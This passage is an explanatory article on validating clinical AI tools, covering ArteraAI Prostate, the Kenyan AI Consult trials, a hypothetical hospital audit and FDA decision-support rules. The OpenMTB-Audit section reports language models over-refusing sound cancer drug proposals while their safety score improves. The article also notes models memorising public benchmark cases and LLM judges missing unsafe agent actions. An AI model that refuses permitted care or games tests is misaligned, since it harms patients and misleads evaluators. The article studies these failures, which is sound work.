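In July 2025 the FDA authorised software called ArteraAI Prostate to estimate the ten-year risks of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer in men aged 55 or older. The authorisation does not mention predicting who will benefit from hormone therapy. The FDA's decision summary shows that this version uses only the slide images. A laboratory can enter clinical data, which appear on the report but do not affect the result.

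Artera sells the ArteraAI Prostate Test in the United States as a laboratory-developed test, a category the FDA generally does not review before sale. An oncologist who sees "FDA-authorised" next to the ArteraAI name should therefore check which product and which result the authorisation covers.

The FDA's main evidence came from 886 men at three US sites. Within ten years, the cancer had spread in 28.1% of the men in the high-risk category and 3.3% of those in the low-risk category, compared with 8.1% overall. In the low-risk category, the risk of spread was 9.0% for African American men and 2.9% for other men, so an African American man with a "low" result could have a risk above the study's average. But the 9.0% is very imprecise because only 72 of the men in the study were African American, and the FDA advises doctors to take the small number into account.

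### How the test changes decisions

Validation shows whether a result is accurate, but not whether patients do better when their doctors have it. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 200 men in ASTuTE, an Australian study of men with intermediate-risk cancer. Each man and his doctor decided about hormone therapy, received the test report and decided again. After the report, 52 of the 74 men who had chosen hormone therapy decided against it, and three of the 126 who had decided against it changed their minds.

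The study had no control group, so some men might have changed their minds after a second conversation anyway. Artera was a partner in the research, and its chief medical officer is an author of the paper. Nobody yet knows how the men will fare. A US registry that Artera started in August 2026 will also only observe men who have the test. To find out whether the test improves care, researchers would have to choose at random which doctors see the result.

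ASTuTE shows why a predictive result is not enough by itself. The test was positive for 30 men, but 17 of them went without hormone therapy. Their median ten-year risk of metastasis was 2.5%. If that is the risk without hormone therapy, and the therapy cuts it by the same proportion as in RTOG 9408, it would fall to about 0.9%. Doctors would have to treat about 60 such men to prevent one metastasis, compared with about ten of the men who tested positive in RTOG 9408. Declining hormone therapy was therefore reasonable for many of the 17, even if the prediction was correct.

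The test was positive for 34% of the men in RTOG 9408 but for only 15% of the Australians, and the reason is unclear. The Australians may have had different tumours, modern slides and scanners may have shifted the scores, or the commercial version of the test may differ from the one in the trial. If the tumours were different, the result could still be right for each man, but if the scanners shifted the scores, some men who need hormone therapy are getting a negative result.

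### The dispute over accuracy and explanation

The philosopher Alex London defended the use of accurate but unexplained tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding its mechanism. They rely on evidence that patients benefit. Many treatments with a convincing rationale, meanwhile, have turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate tool. He also wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks on which it has proved reliable.

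Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that a doctor who sees a highlighted area on an X-ray will tend to assume the model detected whatever a doctor would have looked for there. They recommend thorough validation instead of explanations of individual decisions.

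The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that explanations added to an opaque model are unreliable, but argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that developers should build models people can read, such as a short list of factors with points for each. She disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. A readable model also lets users see what information it lacks and allow for it. For example, an oncologist who saw that a points list had no entry for radiotherapy dose would know to be careful with a man receiving a much higher dose than the men in the original trial.

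London's position seems right for a man who resembles the patients in RTOG 9408 and will have similar treatment, because the trial result is better evidence than any explanation of his score. Rudin's objection is stronger for the Australian men. If the model were readable, researchers could look for the feature that had become rarer since the 1990s and judge whether the tumours or the scanning had changed.

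Clinicians can also find a tool's limits without knowing how it works. The FDA's order sets limits on age, type of biopsy and scanner, and requires the labelling to describe situations in which the software may fail, all of which an oncologist can check. Researchers found the higher risk among African American men in the low-risk category by following patients and counting metastases, and a readable formula might not have revealed it.

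A readable alternative would also have to predict who benefits from hormone therapy. The NCCN risk groups are easy to understand, but Spratt and colleagues cite evidence that the groups do not predict this. Until someone builds a readable model that does, clinicians who avoid the opaque one must go without that prediction.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

London's condition is difficult to apply to a language model that comments on any case. The most informative tests so far come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in the visit. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice the officer can ignore, and red opens a warning the officer must acknowledge. Each response includes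 a rationale and a suggested action. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a baby with a heart defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper's figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and about 57% without it.

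OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the written record, so if the tool prompted officers to write fuller notes, it could have improved the ratings more than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

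The benefit also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, officers often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. The larger reduction came after Penda began coaching officers and showing them how their responses to warnings compared with their colleagues'.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a larger test of patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The failure rate was 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

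After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably had opposite signs because the clinics' patients were split unevenly between the groups. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. The tool's effect might range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

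Independent experts again rated the notes and treatment plans as better in the AI group. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases. Every warning came with a rationale, but good advice still went unused, which may be one reason the tool did not clearly improve outcomes.

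Outcome evidence is harder to obtain for a language model than for ArteraAI. Spratt and colleagues ran a locked model on stored slides and compared its predictions with 15 years of follow-up. Researchers could similarly give a language model patient records from a finished trial such as ATOMIC. If the patients for whom it recommended atezolizumab benefited more from the drug than the others did, its recommendations would have passed the test used for predictive markers. But the result would apply only to one treatment decision, one version of the model and one way of asking the question.

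New versions of AI models come out faster than trials of them can be published. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and published in June 2026, when other researchers were already testing GPT-5.5. They describe their results as a benchmark for that time and expect newer versions to do better. However, an update can also make a model's advice less safe, as happened between the two Gemini versions. Artera can add scanners to its authorised software under a plan that the FDA approved in advance, but it must make a new submission for other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

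A trial across all of primary care also provides little evidence about any single kind of decision. About 60% of the Kenyan patients had a fever or an infection, so even a large fall in treatment failures among them would not show whether the same model can choose a regimen for colon cancer.

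## A hospital audit worked through step by step

A hospital cannot determine from published studies how a tool will perform with its own patients, records and software version. An audit, which is a planned test of the tool's outputs on chosen cases, gives better evidence. The hospital and results in this example are hypothetical. The hospital's tumour board discusses about 600 patients with colorectal cancer a year, and the hospital is considering a tool in which a language model reads a patient's file and drafts a treatment recommendation without verifiable reasons.

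### Defining the use and choosing the cases

The hospital first writes down what the tool is for. The tool will draft recommendations for adults with colorectal cancer, and the board's oncologists and surgeons will read the drafts before the meeting. Junior doctors on night duty are not allowed to use it, because no specialist would be there to object.

The description also specifies the model's version, settings, prompt and accompanying guideline text. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave the same cases to 24 configurations of 17 models. Among those that answered a question about opioid doses, one configuration chose the high dose for a White male patient in 6% of responses and another in 93%. An audit of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another. The hospital also decides in advance which results would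 stop the project, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing them.

For the main test, the hospital uses the last 200 patients the board discussed, including those with incomplete files. The tool receives the same unedited notes the board received. Because this group may not include anyone with complete DPD deficiency, for whom capecitabine can be fatal, the hospital adds 40 cases selected for rare or dangerous features, such as DPD deficiency, kidney failure, severe autoimmune disease or a missing test result on which the choice of drug depends.

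### Reference answers and blinded review

Three specialists who did not treat these patients list the acceptable treatments for each case, the unsafe ones, and any facts the tool should ask for before making a recommendation. They finish before anyone runs the tool, because seeing a plausible recommendation could influence what they consider acceptable. Listing the acceptable treatments also keeps reasonable alternatives to the board's decision from counting as errors.

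Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 real cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. Each action received three ratings.

Staff at the hypothetical hospital then put the tool's recommendations and the board's original decisions into the same format and mix them. Two oncologists from another hospital grade both without knowing which is which. Staff save each reviewer's first grades so they can measure how often the two agreed before discussing their differences. Farzaliyeva and colleagues did not systematically record this in their Ankara study of colorectal cancer, whose raters came from the study's own board.

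Reviewers have to grade what a recommendation leaves out as well as what it contains. In the NOHARM study, more than 80% of the severe errors across models were omissions. Following the worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases, and doing nothing could have caused it in 37%. The reviewers also note the type of failure, such as choosing a drug before a necessary test result is available.

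| Constructed results | Tool, 200 recent cases | Board, 200 recent cases | Tool, 40 selected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, or a minor flaw | 178 | 185 | 27 |
| Could cause delay or avoidable side effects | 18 | 12 | 7 |
| Unsafe: could cause death, lasting injury or a lost chance of cure | 4 | 3 | 6 |

### What four unsafe answers in 200 mean

After the first 100 recent cases, the reviewers had found no unsafe answers from the tool, and some colleagues wanted to stop there. To see why that would have been premature, let p be the true rate of unsafe answers. The chance of seeing none in 100 cases is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

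p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%

With 600 patients a year, a rate of 3% would mean 18 unsafe recommendations. After n cases without an unsafe recommendation, the upper bound on the rate is approximately 3/n.

The next 100 cases contained four unsafe answers. This is less surprising than it looks, because a tool with a true rate of 2% gets through 100 cases without an unsafe answer about 13% of the time. For 4 in 200, the hospital uses the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook formula when events are rare:

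[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is 200 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is roughly 0.8% to 5.0%, or 5 to 30 patients a year. The board's three unsafe decisions give a similar range, so the audit cannot show that either is safer. Both ranges assume that future patients will resemble the last 200 and that the reviewers' grades are right.

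The selected cases should be analyzed separately. Combining them with the others would give 10 unsafe answers in 240, but that rate would be meaningless because the hospital chose how many dangerous cases to include. The selected cases are useful for studying individual failures. In four of the six failures, the tool recommended full-dose capecitabine for a patient with complete DPD deficiency, and each time the DPYD result was in a scanned laboratory report. The hospital can act on this pattern without a confidence interval.

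### Agreement beyond chance

The hospital also compares the type of treatment the tool recommended with the type the board chose. The two matched for 160 of the 200 patients (80%). The tool recommended chemotherapy for 144 patients (72%), and the board chose it for the same number.

| | Board chose chemotherapy | Board chose something else |
|---|---|---|
| Tool chose chemotherapy | 124 | 20 |
| Tool chose something else | 20 | 36 |

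Cohen's kappa, also used in the South Korean study, corrects for agreement expected by chance. Random recommendations in the same proportions would have matched the board on chemotherapy for 0.72 × 0.72 = 51.8% of patients and on something else for 0.28 × 0.28 = 7.8%, so chance agreement is 59.7%.

kappa = (0.80 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.50

The tool therefore achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. It missed 20 of the 56 patients for whom the board wanted something other than chemotherapy. In the Ankara study, raw agreement was slightly higher, at 85%, but kappa was 0.79. That board's decisions were spread over six categories, so chance agreement was only about 28%.

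Kappa is also useful for checking how well the reviewers agree with each other. Suppose each marks 6 of the tool's 200 answers as unsafe, but only three answers are on both lists. They agree on 97% of the answers, mainly because nearly all are plainly safe, but kappa is 0.48. The hospital should then focus more on why its reviewers disagree about which answers are unsafe than on the tool's exact score.

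### Needless refusals in OpenMTB-Audit

A tool can avoid unsafe advice by rejecting almost everything. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *OpenMTB-Audit* how a safety score can reward this. They invented 500 lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug, and tested whether models could sort the proposals correctly.

| Correct label | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence supports the drug, and the file contains the necessary facts | 200 |
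| Partially supported | The drug suits the tumour, but an oncologist should review it because, for example, the patient is very frail | 60 |
| Unsupported | The drug does not suit the tumour's mutation or the type of cancer | 180 |
| Insufficient information | The file lacks a decisive fact | 60 |

Ashrafi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both now old, with four kinds of prompt each. All eight configurations mislabelled at least 83.3% of the partially supported cases. The researchers call this over-refusal, but the errors include two opposite mistakes. With a checklist in its prompt, GPT-4o refused 29 of the 60 cases by labelling them unsupported, and it labelled the other 31 supported, approving the drug without the necessary caution.

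The 200 sound proposals are a better measure of needless refusal. The paper's accuracy figures imply that GPT-4o with a simple prompt approved about 154 of them. When the researchers gave it retrieved evidence and told it to verify each proposal in seven steps, it approved only about 74. With the stricter procedure, it approved three fewer unsupported drugs and 12 fewer cases with missing information, but also about 80 fewer sound proposals. The safety score nevertheless rose from 76.4 to 90.9 out of 100. A tool that labelled every proposal unsupported would score at least 80 by the paper's formula.

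Ashrafi and colleagues' own program, which follows fixed rules and contains no language model, mislabelled only four of the 60 partially supported cases and approved about 168 of the 200 sound ones. But they designed the rules and the cases together, and acknowledge this is not independent validation. When they removed the program's information on five kinds of tumour, it handled cases involving those tumours cautiously, and its accuracy on them fell to 47.9%.

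Two oncologists also labelled 50 of the cases. One agreed with the benchmark on all 50 and the other on 34 (kappa 0.55). They differed most over missing information. The second oncologist labelled only one of the benchmark's ten "insufficient information" cases that way, and would often accept a drug based on the tumour's mutation alone. Before the audit, the hypothetical hospital therefore decides which missing facts should block a recommendation. It then counts how often the tool asks for more information when the specialists considered the file complete.

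### Repeating and rewording the cases

A single run shows only one of the answers the tool may give. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran each of 16 invented cases ten times with identical wording. The main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of the possible pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Turning the randomness setting to zero eliminated the differences in three of four models on local computers, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave varying answers.

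The hospital runs each case five times. If a dangerous answer appears in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Raising this chance to 95% would take 29 runs. Five runs are too few to rule out a dangerous answer in an individual case, but they are useful across the audit. If 20 cases each had a dangerous answer that appeared in 10% of runs, five runs per case would expose about eight of them. The hospital calculates its error rate from the first run and has the reviewers grade any new recommendation that appears later. It could also have the tool run five times for each patient and show only the most common answer. This removed 39% of the disagreement in the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, but it makes advice more consistent without making it more accurate.

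For the rewording test, a clinician rewrites 50 files, changing the order and phrasing but none of the facts that matter. Wu and colleagues had physicians prepare ten variants of each NOHARM case without changing the right advice, and every model did worse on the variants. The hospital compares its result with that of its repeat test. If the advice changes in 9% of pairs when the file stays the same and in 12% after rewording, the wording explains only a small part of the 12%.

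### Changing one clinical fact

Advice can also stay the same when it should change. To check for this, the hospital writes 40 pairs of files. The two files in each pair differ in one fact that should change the recommendation. The specialists specify in advance how the advice should change, which they don't do in the removal test for explanations.

Some questions have an exact answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gives the example of a first dose of the anti-clotting drug heparin for a patient weighing 50 kg. The dose is 60 ml per kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units per ml, or 1,500 units. If the patient weighs 100 kg, the dose should double to 3,000 units, and MedGemma's answer did. But the models in that study had to devise the changes themselves, and only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. The target was the first answer option that differed from the model's original choice,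 so some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small, realistic change. The hospital has its clinicians write the changes instead.

Ten of the pairs change a normal DPYD result, typed into the notes, to complete deficiency. The tool stops recommending capecitabine in all ten, so it can apply the result when it is typed. It failed in the selected cases because it cannot read the result in a scanned document. Outsiders could not tell whether Watson's bevacizumab recommendation came from failing to read patient information or failing to apply it. Another ten pairs change the tumour to mismatch repair deficient. In four of these, the tool still recommends chemotherapy alone, although the patient should also be offered atezolizumab. The hospital asks the vendor which version of the guideline the tool uses.

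### Decision2Care and its record of probabilities

Some designs make such tests easier. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system for emergency and intensive care. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as possible diagnoses or next actions, instead of writing text. Fixed rules then choose the most probable action, or order a test if its probability is at least 0.5. The system stores the question, the information available at that moment, the probabilities and the rule.

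One patient had pain in the upper abdomen after an operation to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the model gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder, and a blood clot in the lungs only 0.05. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a chest CT. The clot was the correct diagnosis. Another patient had appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor. In the record, the system first selected a regimen with ceftriaxone, then one with cefazolin. An allergy check flagged both before the system chose metronidazole with ciprofloxacin.

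This record faithfully shows how the probabilities led to an action, much as MYCIN's record showed which rules it had applied, but it does not show why the model assigned those probabilities. To find out, a reviewer can remove a result and rerun the case, which takes about two seconds and costs less than a cent. When Bao and colleagues removed two pancreatic enzyme tests from the files of 37 patients with pancreatitis, accuracy fell by 54.1 percentage points. Removing any other source of information made no difference for these patients.

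Decision2Care correctly diagnosed 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for agents built on language models. The system was highly confident in 269 cases and wrong in four of them. The researchers traced each of the four errors to a single imaging report, and leaving that report out corrected the diagnosis in three cases. In the fourth, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and Decision2Care adopted that diagnosis.

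A hospital should not assume that the system is right nine times out of ten when it gives a probability of 0.9. Bao and colleagues tested whether higher confidence went with fewer errors, but not whether the system's probabilities match the actual error rates in the patients a hospital would treat. The system cannot recommend anything that is not on its list. The study did not cover cancer treatment. Nobody has yet tested whether clinicians who see the record catch more mistakes.

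### Changing only who the patient is

The hospital next changes one personal detail that should not affect treatment. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changed the patient's sex and first name, kept the symptoms, test results and medical history the same, and left out sex-specific conditions such as ovarian or prostate disease. The hospital needs to choose the detail carefully. A patient's income should not affect the choice of drug, but living alone might if the treatment involves a pump at home.

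Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, ran a study that varied only such details. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. Members of the team also tested a newer model, GPT-5, and found it no better than GPT-4o in this respect (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, *New Model, Old Risks?*, 2025).

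Young and Matthews reached a different result for pain treatment in November 2026. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons by race and sex showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Both findings can be right, because Young and Matthews did not vary income, housing or sexual orientation. Their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations, so a hospital should not take the result as proof that the models are fair.

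Random variation complicates all such tests. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues added a race and sex to exam questions and found that 20.3% of answers changed, but some of these changes were probably random, as in the removal test. The added text also sometimes contradicted the question, because it described the patient as 45 years old whenever the opening gave no age, even if the question was about a newborn.

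Bellibatlu and colleagues give a formula for a yes-or-no decision on one case:

expected rate of changed answers = average disagreement on repeats + (difference in probability)²

Suppose the tool recommends chemotherapy in 50% of runs when a file describes a man and in 60% when the same file describes a woman. Two runs for the man will disagree 50% of the time and two runs for the woman 48% of the time, an average of 49%. A run for the man and a run for the woman will disagree 50% of the time. The ten-point difference between the sexes therefore raises the rate of disagreement by only one point, and an audit that only counts disagreements would almost certainly miss it.

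The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. The hospital runs its 200 recent cases twice, once with the patient listed as male and once as female, leaving out any case where treatment should depend on sex. Software then compares the recommended treatments. If 20 recommendations change, 10 in each direction, there is no sign of bias. Suppose instead that changing the patient from male to female removes chemotherapy in 15 cases and adds it in 5. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

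A tool that passes this test can still make more mistakes in one group of real patients, for example because their files contain less information. The hospital therefore also compares the reviewers' grades by age, sex, ethnicity and need for an interpreter. In the Ankara study, MedGemma disagreed with the board more often about frailer patients and about patients whose tumours had microsatellite instability (a sign of mismatch repair deficiency) or had no result for it. Only 22 of the 300 patients were known to have tumours with this instability, so Farzaliyeva and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. Some groups in the constructed hospital are also small. It finds no unsafe answers among its 30 patients who needed an interpreter, but the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

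### Updates, overrides and incidents

The vendor corrects the scanning fault and updates the guideline. Both corrections change the tool, so the hospital repeats the audit before approving the tool for a limited trial. Later it runs the 40 selected cases and the 40 changed-fact pairs every month, because the company that hosts a model can change it without notice. It repeats the full audit for each announced new version and compares the results case by case, because two versions could each give four unsafe answers but for different patients.

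The hospital does not share the test cases with the vendor. Wu and colleagues showed why by letting two models memorise the public part of NOHARM. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones.

During the trial, the hospital records each recommendation, the version of the tool that produced it, the board's decision and the reason for any difference. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. A low rate could mean the advice is good or the board has stopped checking it, and a high rate could mean doctors are rejecting good advice, as often happened in the Kenyan clinics. An outside oncologist therefore reviews a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations each month.

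Staff also report any unsafe recommendation, including those the board stopped. With 50 patients a month and a true rate of 2%, the hospital should expect one unsafe recommendation a month on average. It would see none in about 36% of months, so a month without one is weak evidence that the tool is safe. Four or more would occur in fewer than 2% of months at that rate, so if the monthly count reaches four, the hospital suspends the tool and investigates.

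### Costs and small hospitals

Specialists' time costs far more than running the software. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for more than 37,000 short responses from hosted models. If each of the three specialists needs 10 minutes per case to write the reference answers, 240 cases take 120 hours. If each of the two reviewers needs 5 minutes to grade each of the 440 recommendations from the tool and the board, grading adds about 73 hours. The oncologist in the Brazilian breast cancer study took 95 minutes per patient to check supporting claims, and checking all 240 cases that thoroughly would take 380 hours. The hospital therefore grades every recommendation but checks supporting claims only in a sample.

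A hospital with 60 colorectal patients a year cannot learn much about rare errors by itself. If it found no unsafe answers in a year's cases, the true rate could still be as high as 4.9%. Five such hospitals could pool 300 cases, and finding no unsafe answers would lower the upper bound to about 1%. But that bound applies to the average of the five, and one hospital's rate might be higher, for example because only its laboratory sends scanned reports. Each hospital should therefore still run the selected cases and changed-fact pairs through its own system. These tests need only a few dozen files, most of which hospitals can share.

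### Using one model to grade another

A second language model could do much of the grading at little cost, but its accuracy depends heavily on the information it receives. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system and planted one error in each copy, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six models then judged the 416 faulty copies and the correct originals. Given only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the originals and could not distinguish them from the faulty copies. When also given the agent's actions and the data it had received, they flagged only 6% to 8% of the originals and distinguished the faulty copies much better.

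Also showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made them worse at detecting misreported test results. MedGemma, the only medical model among the six, was the only one to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. The judges and a program that checked the full record against fixed rules together caught 97% of the planted errors. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the rules covered many of the same kinds of error that Ghafouri had planted.

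A grader from the tool's own model family may also share its blind spots, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing a grader before use, for example by reordering the answers or attributing the same answer to different models, and checking whether the score changes.

The hospital in this example could use a grader from a different company and give it the full file and the specialists' reference answers. Reviewers would then grade every answer the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes. Suppose the grader passes 170 of the 200 answers and the reviewers check 60 of them. If six of the 170 were unsafe, the reviewers would have about a 7% chance of missing all six.

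## The FDA's requirement that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, decision-support software can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. If they can't, the software is a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

Congress made this distinction in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* describes the act as a response to software companies that had pressed for clarity about plans to regulate stand-alone medical software. The act excluded five kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including billing systems, wellness apps and some decision support for clinicians.

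### The four criteria

Decision-support software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a published study or a guideline.
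3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains in a guidance document, which is not legally binding, how it interprets the criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) was the first final version, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced it on 6 January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current text, including a small correction made on 29 January. Two of the examples in the current guidance come from cancer care.

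| Criterion | Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs | Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Meets it: uses the diagnosis and demographics | Meets it: uses the written report, not the image |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it: searches a database of clinical studies | Meets it: uses the patient's record |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Meets it: gives a prioritised list of approved drugs | Meets it: gives a list of options |
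| 4. Reviewable basis | Meets it: shows the inputs, the full study reports, the reason for the ranking and the studies closest to this patient | Fails: does not adequately show the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables that influenced the advice |

The mammogram software is therefore a device, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and report its overall performance. Good results may persuade the FDA to authorise a device, but they do not take software out of the device definition, so a company cannot rely here on Alex London's argument that proven accuracy can stand in for an explanation.

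Whether software is legally a device can depend more on the information it displays than on its algorithm. Another example in the guidance is software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of studies, much as the chemotherapy software does. It is a device because the clinician cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. The developer could change its legal status by adding that information.

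The type of input can make software a device, however clear the explanation for its recommendations. Software that lists the approved lung cancer drugs after an oncologist types in the result of an authorised test for EGFR mutations can be exempt. But if the software reads the file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine and recommends approved drugs, it is a device. ArteraAI Prostate also fails the first criterion, because it analyses images of biopsy slides.

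### What changed between 2022 and 2026

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific treatment | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails the third criterion | The FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores, such as long-term cardiovascular risk |
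| An urgent decision | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Considered mainly under the fourth, which it still fails |
| Description of the method | A summary of the "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", in as much detail as the user needs |

The FDA cited automation bias to justify its 2022 position on single-treatment recommendations, writing that a user is "more likely to accept a single output as correct" than to weigh a list. The 2026 version drops that passage. It still discusses automation bias, but under the fourth criterion and mainly in connection with urgent decisions.

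Under the new policy on single options, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, but the FDA "does not intend to enforce requirements" against its maker. The policy also applies only if the clinician can review the basis of the advice. A program that returned only "capecitabine plus oxaliplatin" for the patient with stage III colon cancer would not qualify, because it gives no basis. It would probably also fail the other condition, since the NCCN guidelines permit FOLFOX as well.

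The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide when only one option is appropriate. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) warns that this leaves the decision to developers, who have a commercial interest in the answer. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic. Doctors can often choose between several, so the agency may intend the "only one option" condition to be read loosely.

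None of the policy's examples involves choosing a cancer drug, and the condition would be hard to apply to that choice because tumour boards can disagree about the same patient and a new approval can change the options. Software can also arrive at a single option because it lacks a fact. For example, if it never received the patient's mismatch repair status, chemotherapy alone might look like the only reasonable choice.

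The FDA still holds that a clinician with little time cannot review the basis of the advice, so the change for urgent decisions is smaller than it looks. A sepsis alarm, for example, counts as a medical device under both versions of the guidance.

### What the labelling should tell the clinician

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give:

- the intended use, users and patients
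- the inputs the software needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language summary of the general approach, such as an "expert panel" or "AI/ML techniques"
- a description of the data, so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients
- the results of validation studies, including groups in which performance is untested or varies widely

The output for each patient should also show relevant facts and "other knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted data. A developer may use a different approach if it still lets the clinician review the basis of the recommendation.

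Labelling of this kind would have helped Watson's customers. An expert panel is an acceptable basis for recommendations, so IBM could have disclosed how few doctors had trained the software and that they had used invented patients. An oncologist in Seoul could then have decided how much to trust a recommendation marked green.

Showing clinicians which data are missing could prevent more immediate harm. In the hypothetical audit, the tool missed DPYD results in scanned laboratory reports. A line reading "DPYD result: not found" would have prompted the oncologist to look for the report, even if nobody understood how the model weighed the other facts.

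The FDA does not review exempt software before sale, so the developer judges whether its own explanation is good enough, and a false or incomplete description may go unnoticed. As a safeguard, the Cures Act lets the US health secretary return a type of software to FDA oversight, after notice and a period for comment, by finding it "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". But this power is for dangerous software, and it does not make anyone responsible for routinely checking labels.

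### Whether a language model can meet the fourth criterion

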